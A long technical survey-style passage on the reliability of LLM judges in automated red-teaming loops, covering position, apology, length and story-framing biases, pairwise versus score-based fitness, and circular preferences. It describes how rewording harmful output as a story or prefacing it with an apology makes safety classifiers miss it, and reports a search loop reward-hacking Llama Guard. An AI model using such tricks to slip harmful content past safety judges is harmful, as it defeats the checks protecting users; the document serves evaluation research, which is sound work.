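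*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this model to three judges comparing news summaries at temperature zero. Converted to the scale used here, b was about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative value favours the second slot. The estimate for DeepSeek was compatible with no position bias. These values imply that, ties aside, Haiku would choose the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 75% and DeepSeek 55%.

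In the raw verdicts, Haiku's preferred summary changed with the order on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of those pairs and the first slot both times on one. The judges had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so the same models might behave differently if they could reason first.

### Frontier judges, and the missing test for harm

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a swap test on eight more capable judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pair was the same chatbot answer with the same advertisement inserted at two points. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the two versions swapped places. The rate ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.1 to 44% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

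A judge can be inconsistent without favouring either slot on average. For overall preference, GPT-5.4's order effect was about −0.04 when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and −0.05 when it did not, neither significantly different from zero. Yet swapping the order changed 13% of its verdicts with the label and 23% without it. It declared a tie less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the changes were reversals. They could be run-to-run variation, or order effects that favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Ai and colleagues judged each pair only once in each order, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

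Swap error depended on the question as well as the judge. With labelled advertisements, GPT-5.4 had a swap error of 18% when asked which advertisement was easier to notice and 52% when asked which it would be more likely to click. A judge asked which response is "more harmful" might also be more consistent if the instructions named something specific to look for. Feng and colleagues found some support for this in SAGE, where inconsistency fell by 16% when a judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair.

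None of these experiments asked which response was more harmful. Researchers have tested older judges for order effects in safety comparisons, but a literature search found no swap test of harm verdicts by the newest frontier models. On SAGE's safety questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent for 10% of easy pairs and 27% of hard ones, but the judges were comparing the quality of the answers. Jaipersaud and Creager reversed the order of the harmful actions being compared, with little effect on the ranking, but they used one older model and one-line descriptions. It is therefore unknown how often a current judge would reverse itself on two long harmful responses.

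### Order effects in a list of scores

When a judge grades responses one at a time, there is no first or second response to favor, but another order effect can appear. A judge using a rubric usually picks from a list of scores, each with a description. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treated this as a multiple-choice question and tested whether an option's position in the list affects how often a judge picks it.

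In one study, six open-weight judges used a five-point rubric presented in ten different orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge unaffected by position would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often. Reordering the rubric changed which response scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. When judges scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

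In a search loop, if the rubric always lists its scores in the same order, this bias exposes the candidate and the incumbent to the same distortion, so neither has a built-in advantage. The distortion can still change which of them scores higher. The judge in T-MAP, which sorts attempts into four levels of success, could be subject to it. Averaging over a few random orders can reduce the distortion without much extra compute. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten did, though judges with little position bias improved only slightly.

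### How a split verdict sets the replacement rate

Suppose a judge's order effect adds 1 to the log-odds that it picks whichever item is in the favoured slot, which is about the size of GPT-4o-mini's effect. If the candidate and incumbent are equally harmful, a loop would replace the incumbent 73% of the time if it always put the candidate in the favoured slot, and 27% of the time if it always used the other slot.

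Suppose the judge sees both orders and its two verdicts are independent. The candidate and the incumbent each win both comparisons with probability 0.73 × 0.27, or about 20%. Neither response has an advantage any more, but the verdicts split the other 61% of the time, leaving no winner.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common advice to accept a verdict that is the same in both orders and record a split verdict as a tie. On a leaderboard, a tie can count as half a win for each side. A search loop that stores one prompt per cell has to keep either the candidate or the incumbent, so it needs a rule for splits. The table shows how often the candidate replaces the incumbent under several rules, again with an order effect of 1.

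| Rule | Candidate one unit less harmful | Equally harmful | Candidate one unit more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, candidate in the favoured slot | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| One call, candidate in the other slot | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Both orders, keep the incumbent after a split | 6% | 20% | 44% |
| Both orders, toss a coin after a split | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Both orders, ask again until they agree | 12% | 50% | 88% |

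Keeping the incumbent makes the loop conservative. It rarely accepts a less harmful candidate, but it also rejects more than half of the candidates that are one unit more harmful.

Tossing a coin lets in many more candidates of both kinds. It also makes the second call useless, because the replacement rates are exactly the same as with a single call in random order.

Asking again until the two orders agree separates better candidates from worse ones most sharply. The odds that the candidate wins both orders rather than losing both are

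exp(d + b) × exp(d − b) = exp(2d),

so b drops out completely, whereas averaging the verdicts from the two orders only reduces its influence. The price is more calls: about five per comparison for equally harmful responses, and four when one leads by a unit.

Rainbow Teaming's judge voted four times, twice in each order. If a 2–2 tie leaves the incumbent in place, an equally harmful candidate would replace it 28% of the time under the same assumptions, which include independent verdicts. But if the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as Shaik and colleagues' four judges did, the second call in each order adds no information. Asking again could then resolve a split only if the loop also changed the wording or raised the temperature.

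A large order effect can nearly stop a search or make it accept almost any candidate. With b at 4.7, the size estimated for Haiku on news summaries, a loop that runs the judge in both orders and keeps the incumbent when the two verdicts disagree would replace an equally harmful incumbent less than 1% of the time. Even a candidate two units more harmful, which an unbiased judge would choose 88% of the time, would replace the incumbent only 6% of the time. If the loop instead made one call and always put the candidate in the favoured slot, an equally harmful candidate would win 99% of the time.

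The replacement rate is a poor measure of progress unless the team also knows how presentation order affects the judge's verdicts and how the loop handles split verdicts. Two loops could send the same candidates to the same judge and replace incumbents at very different rates.

Judging in both orders also doubles the number of calls. To predict which pairs need the second call, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would flip when the order was reversed and one whose verdict would not, the classifier ranked them correctly between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge. They did not test whether this would save computation in practice. The method also requires access to the judge's internals, which providers of closed models do not usually give.

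### What swapping leaves in place

Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, gives each response one turn in the favoured position. This cancels the judge's average position bias, but the two verdicts can still disagree when the judge has no clear preference. A judge with no position bias that chose independently at random between two equally harmful responses would disagree with itself half the time. Low swap consistency therefore does not prove position bias, and reducing position bias will not necessarily raise consistency.

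Swapping also has no effect on biases unrelated to order. A judge that always picked the longer response would have perfect swap consistency. Shaik and colleagues compared the first verdict on each JudgeBench pair with the benchmark's reference. When swapping changed the verdict, the first one was right 47% to 51% of the time, depending on the judge. When the verdict stayed the same, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. Discarding the verdicts that changed would have made these judges more accurate, but 31% to 40% of the remaining verdicts would still have been wrong.

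## Length, tone and the choice between comparing and scoring

Verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, is the best-known bias that swapping can't remove. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) credits the early evidence to Saito and colleagues in 2023 and Dubois and colleagues in 2024, who found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. Dubois and colleagues also proposed the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate and remove the effect of length on the verdicts. The corrected results agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes.

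Longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge that prefers them may be responding to their content. A 2024 analysis attributed most of the advantage of long answers to this extra information. The analysis led to AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares answers of similar length.

Separating the two explanations requires answers that are longer but say nothing new. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired such answers with shorter ones and found that judges differ in the direction of their bias. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and a Llama model preferred the padded answers, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, each of the five judges chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, but it used only one rubric and one definition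 of length, and the paper warns against generalising from this result.

These studies tested judgments of which answer was better, not which was more harmful. Length and content are even harder to separate in judgments of harm, because adding working steps to criminal instructions makes them longer and more dangerous.

### Five surface features in safety comparisons

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of safety. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five older chatbots answered them, which gave 2,303 pairs of responses. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and two specialists labelled which response in each of these was safer. Three people labelled each of the other pairs. The judge models saw the prompt and both responses,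 and answered with the safer response or a tie, without giving reasons.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then changed the responses in ways meant not to affect their safety. They opened a response with an apology, attributed the response to an invented authority, ended it with an offer of further help, or had a model reword it at greater length. They also swapped the order of the two responses.

One test compared each response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. Its result is a net win rate, the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. The other test, which was closer to normal use, compared responses from two chatbots, altered all of one chatbot's responses, and measured how far that chatbot's win rate moved. In both tests, the results for every change except order were averaged over the two orders in which the responses could appear.

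| Judge | Apology, against own copy | Apology, shift in win rate | Longer wording, against own copy | Longer wording, shift in win rate | Position, shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −22 | −2 | −1 |
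| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −5 | 0 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 | −15 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 12 | −9 | −1 | −23 |

All figures are in percentage points. In the first four columns of figures, a positive number means the judge rated the altered response as safer. In the last column, it means the judge favoured the first position.

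The apology had by far the largest effect in the first test. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer (a bias of up to 98%, according to the paper's text), even though the copy contained every word of the original. Command R had the opposite bias, and only Command R Plus was nearly unaffected. In the second test, position had the largest effect, changing win rates by up to about 30 points, compared with up to 15 for the apology.

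Longer wording moved win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge. Several judges reacted to it in the first test, but most of those rated the longer copy as less safe, contrary to the usual claim about verbosity. The instructions may have helped the judges ignore length, because one of the two worked examples compared a response with a wordier version of itself and gave "tie" as the correct answer. Neither example made a similar comparison for an apology.

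The closing offer of help had little effect on win rates. Several judges rated responses as less safe when they included an invented source. The difference was 48 points for Command R in the first test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat the source as irrelevant to safety, but this is debatable because a false claim may do more harm if it appears to come from an encyclopedia.

Random variation can't explain the larger shifts. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated identical questions at temperature zero, up to 5.7% of individual verdicts changed, but win rates moved by less than one point.

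### Why the two tests gave such different numbers

An apology shifted GPT-4o Mini's judgments in favor of the response containing it by 76 points in one test and 12 in the other. The Bradley-Terry model suggests how one effect could produce both results. If an apology adds a constant to a response's safety score and ties are ignored, a net win rate of 76 points between otherwise equal responses means the apologetic one wins 88% of the time, which corresponds to a constant of about 2. If the apologetic response is actually 4 units less safe than its rival, the same constant raises its chance of winning from 2% to 12%, a gain of only 10 points.

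A surface feature that decides between two similarly harmful responses may barely matter when one is much more harmful than the other, so the average shift in win rate depends on how many pairs of each kind the test contains. A search loop compares more similarly harmful pairs as its archive fills with successful prompts, so the shift could understate the feature's effect there. The first test could also overstate the effect, because the apology was the only difference for the judge to notice, while two separate responses that are equally harmful would differ in many other ways.

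### Larger judges and panels

Many evaluations use the largest available model as the judge. In this study, larger models agreed with the human labels somewhat more often but were not reliably more robust. When comparing different chatbots, the smaller Llama, Command and Mistral models were less sensitive to position than the larger ones, while in the Claude family the larger model was less sensitive. Two of the judges most affected by the apology, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were among the most widely used.

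Agreement with human labels also predicted robustness poorly. Command R Plus was the judge least affected by most of the changes, but it tied for the lowest agreement with the human labels, at 62%. When most of the responses that people labeled safe contain apologies, a judge could score well by detecting apologies.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested three panels of judges that decided by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. For the third, they picked Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because both agreed well with people and their position biases were opposite. The third panel was the most robust and agreed with people about as often as the best single judge, but it was still sensitive to apologies and position.

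The table shows why choosing panel members to offset one bias may leave another in place. Llama 3 70B favours the first position by 18 points and Claude 3 Sonnet favours the second by 16, so their position biases tend to cancel out. But both favour apologies, and together they can outvote the third member of the panel.

### What an apology effect would do to a search

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked for the safer response, whereas the judge in a red-teaming loop has to pick the more harmful one. If the bias reverses with the question, an apology makes the judge less likely to pick a harmful response.

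Suppose a candidate prompt leads the target to apologise, say that it can't help, and then give complete instructions for a crime. The incumbent's response is blunter but vaguer, and one unit less harmful. Without the apology, the candidate would win 73% of single comparisons. If the apology makes its response seem 2 units less harmful to the judge, it wins only 27%, and the response would need to be 2 units more harmful than the incumbent's to have an even chance. The loop would therefore discard many of the prompts that produce this kind of response. A developer reading the archive could wrongly conclude that the target rarely complies after apologising, and would have few examples for training it not to.

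The instructions to Rainbow Teaming's judge may encourage this error. They count a refusal as a mitigating factor and give an example that begins "I am sorry", but they don't cover responses that apologise and then provide the harmful material anyway. Nobody has published a test of how apologies affect that judge, a Llama 2 model, though the later Llama 3 70B favoured the apologetic copy by 66 points.

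Different judges would distort the archive in different ways. The loop would tend to keep apologetic responses if Command R were the judge, and would favour long-winded ones if it were GPT-4 Turbo, which rated longer rewordings as less safe. Repeated selection can enlarge even a small bias.

Telling the judge to ignore apologies may not work well. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges, including general language models and specialised safety models, followed a different definition of safety given in the prompt. The judges could learn from new information, but seldom changed their evaluations when the context or definition conflicted with the standard of safety they already applied.

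Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions instead, such as whether a response contains misinformation, and having the judge reason before it answers. *Judging the Judges* offers some support for the second idea. On LLMBar, a benchmark that includes attractive answers that fail to follow the instructions, reasoning first was the best single strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama.

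### Harmful content told as a story

Tone also affects judges that label one response at a time. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four such judges, all open models specialised for safety, on 100 responses that people had already labelled, half of them as harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bullet-point list, as formal news and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and 99% of the news versions, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses people considered harmful.

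The judges were less consistent. The HarmBench classifier, which is widely used to calculate attack success rates, missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more harmful responses as stories, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each counts for two percentage points and the small changes mean little, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more responses as stories.

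Red-teaming prompts often ask for fiction. Rainbow Teaming's attack styles include role play, hypotheticals and historical scenarios, which are all likely to produce narrative responses. A judge that overlooks harm in stories would make those parts of the archive look weaker than they are. The red-teaming loop could then discard prompts that work, and an evaluator with the same weakness would report a low success rate for such prompts.

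In a second test, Eiras and colleagues altered the responses to mislead the judges, without removing the harmful material. Under one alteration, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, labelled every harmful response safe. None of the four compares responses, so the study shows that scoring responses one by one doesn't remove the influence of tone. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether comparing them would reduce it.

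### Rainbow Teaming's case for comparing

Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for using a pairwise judge. First, comparisons agree better with people's judgments than scores do, as Zheng and colleagues found. Samvelyan and colleagues expect this advantage to matter most during optimisation, when a search may exploit the evaluator's errors. Second, a score with a fixed maximum can't rank responses that reach it. If the incumbent already scores 1.0, no candidate can score higher, even if its response is much more harmful.

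Samvelyan and colleagues tested these claims by running two versions of the loop against Llama 2-chat 7B. One used the usual pairwise judge. The other replaced the incumbent prompt whenever Llama Guard, the safety classifier, gave the response to the candidate prompt a higher probability of being unsafe. The score-based version had a higher success rate when Llama Guard evaluated the responses, but a lower one when GPT-4 did. Its prompts also looked worse on inspection. The researchers conclude that this version had overfitted to Llama Guard, a case of reward hacking, in which an optimiser raises its score without achieving the intended goal.

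The score-driven version also quickly reached the maximum Llama Guard score and then made few replacements, while the version with the judge kept making them.

The project's first version failed for a related reason, and the team abandoned it after its search fooled the classifier. In Dharna and colleagues' published account, Samvelyan attributes the failure to text so unusual that it confused both the target and the classifier, and says the comparison judge proved "more resilient".

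### Evidence that comparing is easier to distract

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, both compare answers and score them from 1 to 7. For comparisons, they combined the results from both orders and allowed ties. They then rewrote some answers to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the content.

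In one experiment, models judged pairs of MT-Bench answers, then judged them again after the losing answer was rewritten. The rewritten answer overtook the other in about 35% of cases when the models compared the two directly, but in only about 9% when they scored each separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost equal effects. Small and large models were about equally easy to distract in direct comparisons, changing their preference in 32% to 38% of cases on average.

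Another experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs and the words to include, so it was possible to construct two answers that met the rules equally well. The models gave such answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them. In the other comparisons they named a winner, often the answer with the more appealing tone, although the instructions told them to judge only the formatting and to disregard length.

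Tripathi and colleagues also created answers that broke one, two or all three of a prompt's rules. When the tone was unchanged, comparisons and scores both favored the correct answer over the faulty one, especially when the faulty answer broke several rules. Making the faulty answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons when it broke one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of scores.

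Such errors can affect a whole ranking. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply on a leaderboard built from comparisons, but their positions changed less on one built from scores.

### Why the two results can both hold

The two experiments differ in more than their conclusions.

| | Rainbow Teaming's test | Tripathi and colleagues |
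|---|---|---|
| Model that compares | Llama 2 70B | Four Llama and Qwen models |
| Model that scores | Llama Guard | The same four models |
| Type of score | Probability that a response is unsafe | Rating from 1 to 7 |
| Criterion | Harm | Following instructions |
| Origin of misleading features | A search over many candidates | A deliberate rewrite |
| More robust method | Comparing | Scoring |

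Rainbow Teaming's test replaced a general language model given written criteria for harm with a classifier trained to label content, and a vote over four calls with a single number. The better result could therefore come from the judging model, the repeated calls or the comparison itself. A team could isolate the comparison by running one search in which a model compares responses and another in which the same model scores them, then having a held-out judge evaluate both archives. Tripathi and colleagues used the same models for both methods, so their experiment is better evidence about comparing versus scoring. But they measured the effect of one rewrite, while a search tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever wins, so it could still find a weakness in a judge that resists most rewrites.

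The word "score" also covers two different things here. Llama Guard's probability is a fine-grained number, and the loop replaced the incumbent after any increase, however small. A seven-point rating changes only when the judge sees a fairly large difference. (Exact ties would be rare if the ratings kept their decimals, so the high tie rates presumably refer to whole numbers.)

Rounding scores to whole numbers can hide both misleading differences and real ones. Suppose a judge's underlying assessments of two answers are 5.7 and 6.1, and an assertive tone adds 0.5 to the weaker one. In a direct comparison, the weaker answer wins, 6.2 to 6.1. Under rounded scoring, both answers get a 6 with or without the assertive tone, so the tone doesn't affect the result, but the scores also don't show that one answer is better.

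This can't explain the whole advantage of scoring, because scoring still caught answers that broke a single rule, even when their tone was assertive. But a judge can look for a distinct fault such as a missing paragraph or keyword, while two workable plans for the same crime may differ only in how practical they are. Tone may also be part of what a judge of harm should measure. Rainbow Teaming's instructions count glorifying dangerous behaviour as an aggravating factor, so a more enthusiastic response can deserve to win.

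### Are the extra replacements improvements?

The judge's continued replacements improve the archive only if its verdicts on close pairs are informative, and evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether they are.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides evidence that direct comparisons can detect differences that scores miss. GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Among 7,000 pairs, 3,662 received tied scores even though the reference standard favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. A red-teaming loop using those scores would have missed many real improvements. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise finds that comparisons rank systems more reliably than scores from a generic rubric. It also reports that position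 bias is 1.23 times as large as the typical difference between the systems being ranked, unless the evaluation balances the order of the answers.

Yagubyan found that judges forced to choose between two answers sometimes picked a winner even though their own scores for the answers barely differed. When the two small OpenAI judges scored answers separately, the average difference was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. When the same judges compared the answers directly, their choices often changed between runs on questions where the scores were almost equal.

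A judge that votes at random would replace prompts far more often than an accurate one. Suppose 240 challengers reach an occupied cell, and the harmfulness of every response is drawn from the same distribution. A perfect judge would replace the incumbent only about five times, because each new response is less likely than the last to be the most harmful so far. A judge that voted at random four times, with the incumbent surviving ties, would replace it about 75 times. Real candidates may improve as their parents do, so a good judge could make more than five replacements, but a large and steady number of updates could still be a sign of noise. To check whether the prompts are improving, a team could save some from several points in a run and have a held-out judge compare the later ones with the earlier ones.

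A finer scale wouldn't fully solve the problem of the ceiling on classifier scores, because Llama Guard's probability measures the classifier's confidence that a response is unsafe, not how harmful the response is. A crude insult could score 0.99 and a subtle but workable plan for fraud 0.9. Near the ceiling, a score-driven loop may therefore select the most obvious violations instead of the most serious ones.

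### The return to scores

Later systems went back to scores anyway, partly because scoring takes fewer model calls. RainbowPlus (Dang and colleagues) lets each cell hold many prompts. Comparing 20 new candidates with 50 stored prompts would take 1,000 calls, or 2,000 if each pair were judged in both orders, while scoring the candidates takes 20.

RainbowPlus also avoids the ceiling. It keeps every prompt whose score passes a threshold, so it doesn't matter that many score close to 1. The disadvantage is that the loop doesn't favor a severe violation over a mild one once both pass the threshold.

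The scores do carry some information above that threshold. For Ministral 8B, the success rate was 95.6% for the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, 91.7% for the median-scoring prompt and 87.4% for the whole archive. But some of this difference may reflect errors shared by the scorer and the evaluator, which were both versions of Llama Guard 3.

RainbowPlus's advantage over Rainbow Teaming doesn't show which fitness signal is better, because Dang and colleagues also changed the archive and generated 20 candidates per iteration. Their version of Rainbow Teaming succeeded with 36% to 47% of its prompts against Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 iterations, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues reported about 92% for the original against Llama 3 8B after 2,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the target models, evaluators and mutators all differed, but Dang and colleagues' baseline may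 not show what a well-tuned pairwise loop can do.

T-MAP, the red-teaming loop for agents, scores each attempt by its level of success and compares attempts directly only when their levels match. If the judge assigns the levels correctly, an appealing or apologetic tone can't outweigh a difference in level. The judge still has to compare close pairs, however, and these are where it is easiest to distract.

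## Circular preferences

A judge can give the same verdict on a pair every time, regardless of which response it sees first, and its verdicts on three responses can still fail to produce a consistent ranking. If it judges A more harmful than B, B more harmful than C, and C more harmful than A, the verdicts form a cycle, and every ranking contradicts at least one of them.

### Degrees of transitivity

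Verdicts are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. A judge may answer differently from one call to the next, so researchers define transitivity using probabilities and distinguish three strengths. The table shows how often A must beat C under each if A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 80%.

| Condition | Requirement | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least half the time | 50% or more |
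| Moderate stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least as often as the lower of the two rates | 70% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least as often as the higher of the two rates | 80% or more |
| Bradley-Terry model | The odds multiply | 90% |

If a judge violates the weak condition, its majority verdicts form a cycle. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that inconsistency from one choice to the next can't explain such a cycle by itself. A judge that violates only the strong condition still ranks the responses, but its win rates don't fit a single scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explain in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the strong condition holds in every model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise of the same kind to each score. For a loop that records only which response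 won, violations of the weak condition matter most.

### Counting cycles

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed judging a judge by its circular triads, meaning sets of three items whose verdicts form a cycle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the count in modern notation. If the judge compares every pair among n items once, and item i wins s_i times, the number of circular triads is

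T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triads. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, and an item with s_i wins does this in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 triads. Subtracting these triads from the total leaves the circular ones. For example, five responses with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins contain 10 − 8 = 2 circular triads.

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in one triad out of four, because three verdicts have eight possible outcomes and two of them are circular. A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model also produces some cycles by chance, at a rate that depends on how close the responses are. For three responses at equal distances along the scale, the model gives these rates:

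| Gap between neighbours | Chance of a cycle in single verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.4% |

A single cycle among responses that are close in harm is weak evidence of a problem with the judge. Repeating the comparisons is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, so a judge that keeps producing the same cycle and almost never its reverse is not behaving as if it rated harm on a single scale with random error.

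Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible. It is harder to interpret than the plain rate of circular triads because the maximum depends on the number of items. With five items, up to half of all triads can be circular, so coin-flip verdicts average 0.5. With 30 items, the maximum is about 28%, and coin-flip verdicts average 0.09.

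Pokharel and colleagues applied these measures to three small open-weight judges that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. Llama 3 8B had the highest consistency on all four datasets, and Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest on three of them. But Qwen's final rankings changed least between runs, so a judge can produce more cycles than others and still give more stable rankings.

They also report that the share of circular triads barely changed as the number of items grew, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced items predicts a steep fall. This is not good evidence against the model, because they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the whole set.

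### How trade-offs produce cycles

Tversky showed that a sensible rule can produce circular preferences without any randomness. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than a few points, the employer picks the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced one. In a long enough line where each applicant scores slightly higher and has less experience than the one before, the employer prefers each applicant to the next, but prefers the last to the first.

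A judge of harm could do something similar with severity, specificity and offensiveness. Suppose it scores each quality from 1 to 5 and compares severity first. If the severity scores are within one point of each other, it compares specificity, and if those scores are also within one point, it picks the more offensive response.

| Response | Severity | Specificity | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
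| A: exact instructions for shoplifting | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B: a partial plan for burglary, full of slurs | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C: a partial plan for arson, in neutral language | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A beats B because they are similar in severity and A is more specific. B beats C because they are similar in both severity and specificity, and B is more offensive. C beats A because C involves arson, which is clearly more severe than the shoplifting in A. Each verdict is easy to defend, and the judge would give it every time, in either order. Repeating the votes or swapping positions would therefore not remove the cycle.

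To test whether people choose this way, Tversky offered students five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in equal steps while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Of the 18 students, he picked eight whose first choices suggested a cycle and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly. One student chose the larger prize in at least 75% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

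Fewer people showed circular preferences when the options differed more. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the circular pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, which made the differences harder to ignore.

Later researchers have disputed how strong the evidence is, partly because a mixture of consistent rankings can look circular. Suppose a judge ranks three responses A-B-C on a third of its calls, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but across all the calls A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

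Chawla and colleagues propose that language models behave in this way. They had seven open-weight models make forced choices between jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives, and people to sacrifice in a car accident. In the accident task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations of strong transitivity were significantly larger than a single noisy ranking could produce, even when the wording and order were fixed.

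A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did, but it can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 4 31B also had significant violations, even though the mixture fitted to its accident choices contained only one ranking.

The instructions to Rainbow Teaming's judge list several kinds of harm without specifying how to weigh them, so both mechanisms are possible. Jaipersaud and Creager used one-line descriptions, which fitted one scale closely and gave a model less to trade off.

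### How often judges produce cycles

Xu and colleagues measured transitivity in two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared three chatbots' answers to general instructions. They averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Their first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three outcomes break transitivity, whether through a cycle or another pattern, such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C.

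The second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, accounts for the strength of each preference. The Bradley-Terry model can predict how often A should beat B from the results of A against C and B against C. The measure is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between these predictions and the judge's actual probabilities, and it is zero when the two agree.

| Measure | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
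|---|---|---|
| Instructions with a violation, counting near-even verdicts as ties | 4% to 8% | 21% to 23% |
| Instructions with a violation, without ties | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0.2% to 2.0% |
| Soft non-transitivity deviation | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.27 |

Each range covers four sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo had the most violations when all three chatbots were similar in ability, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate hardly depended on which chatbots were compared. Strict cycles were rare for both judges, at rates far below the 25% expected from coin flips.

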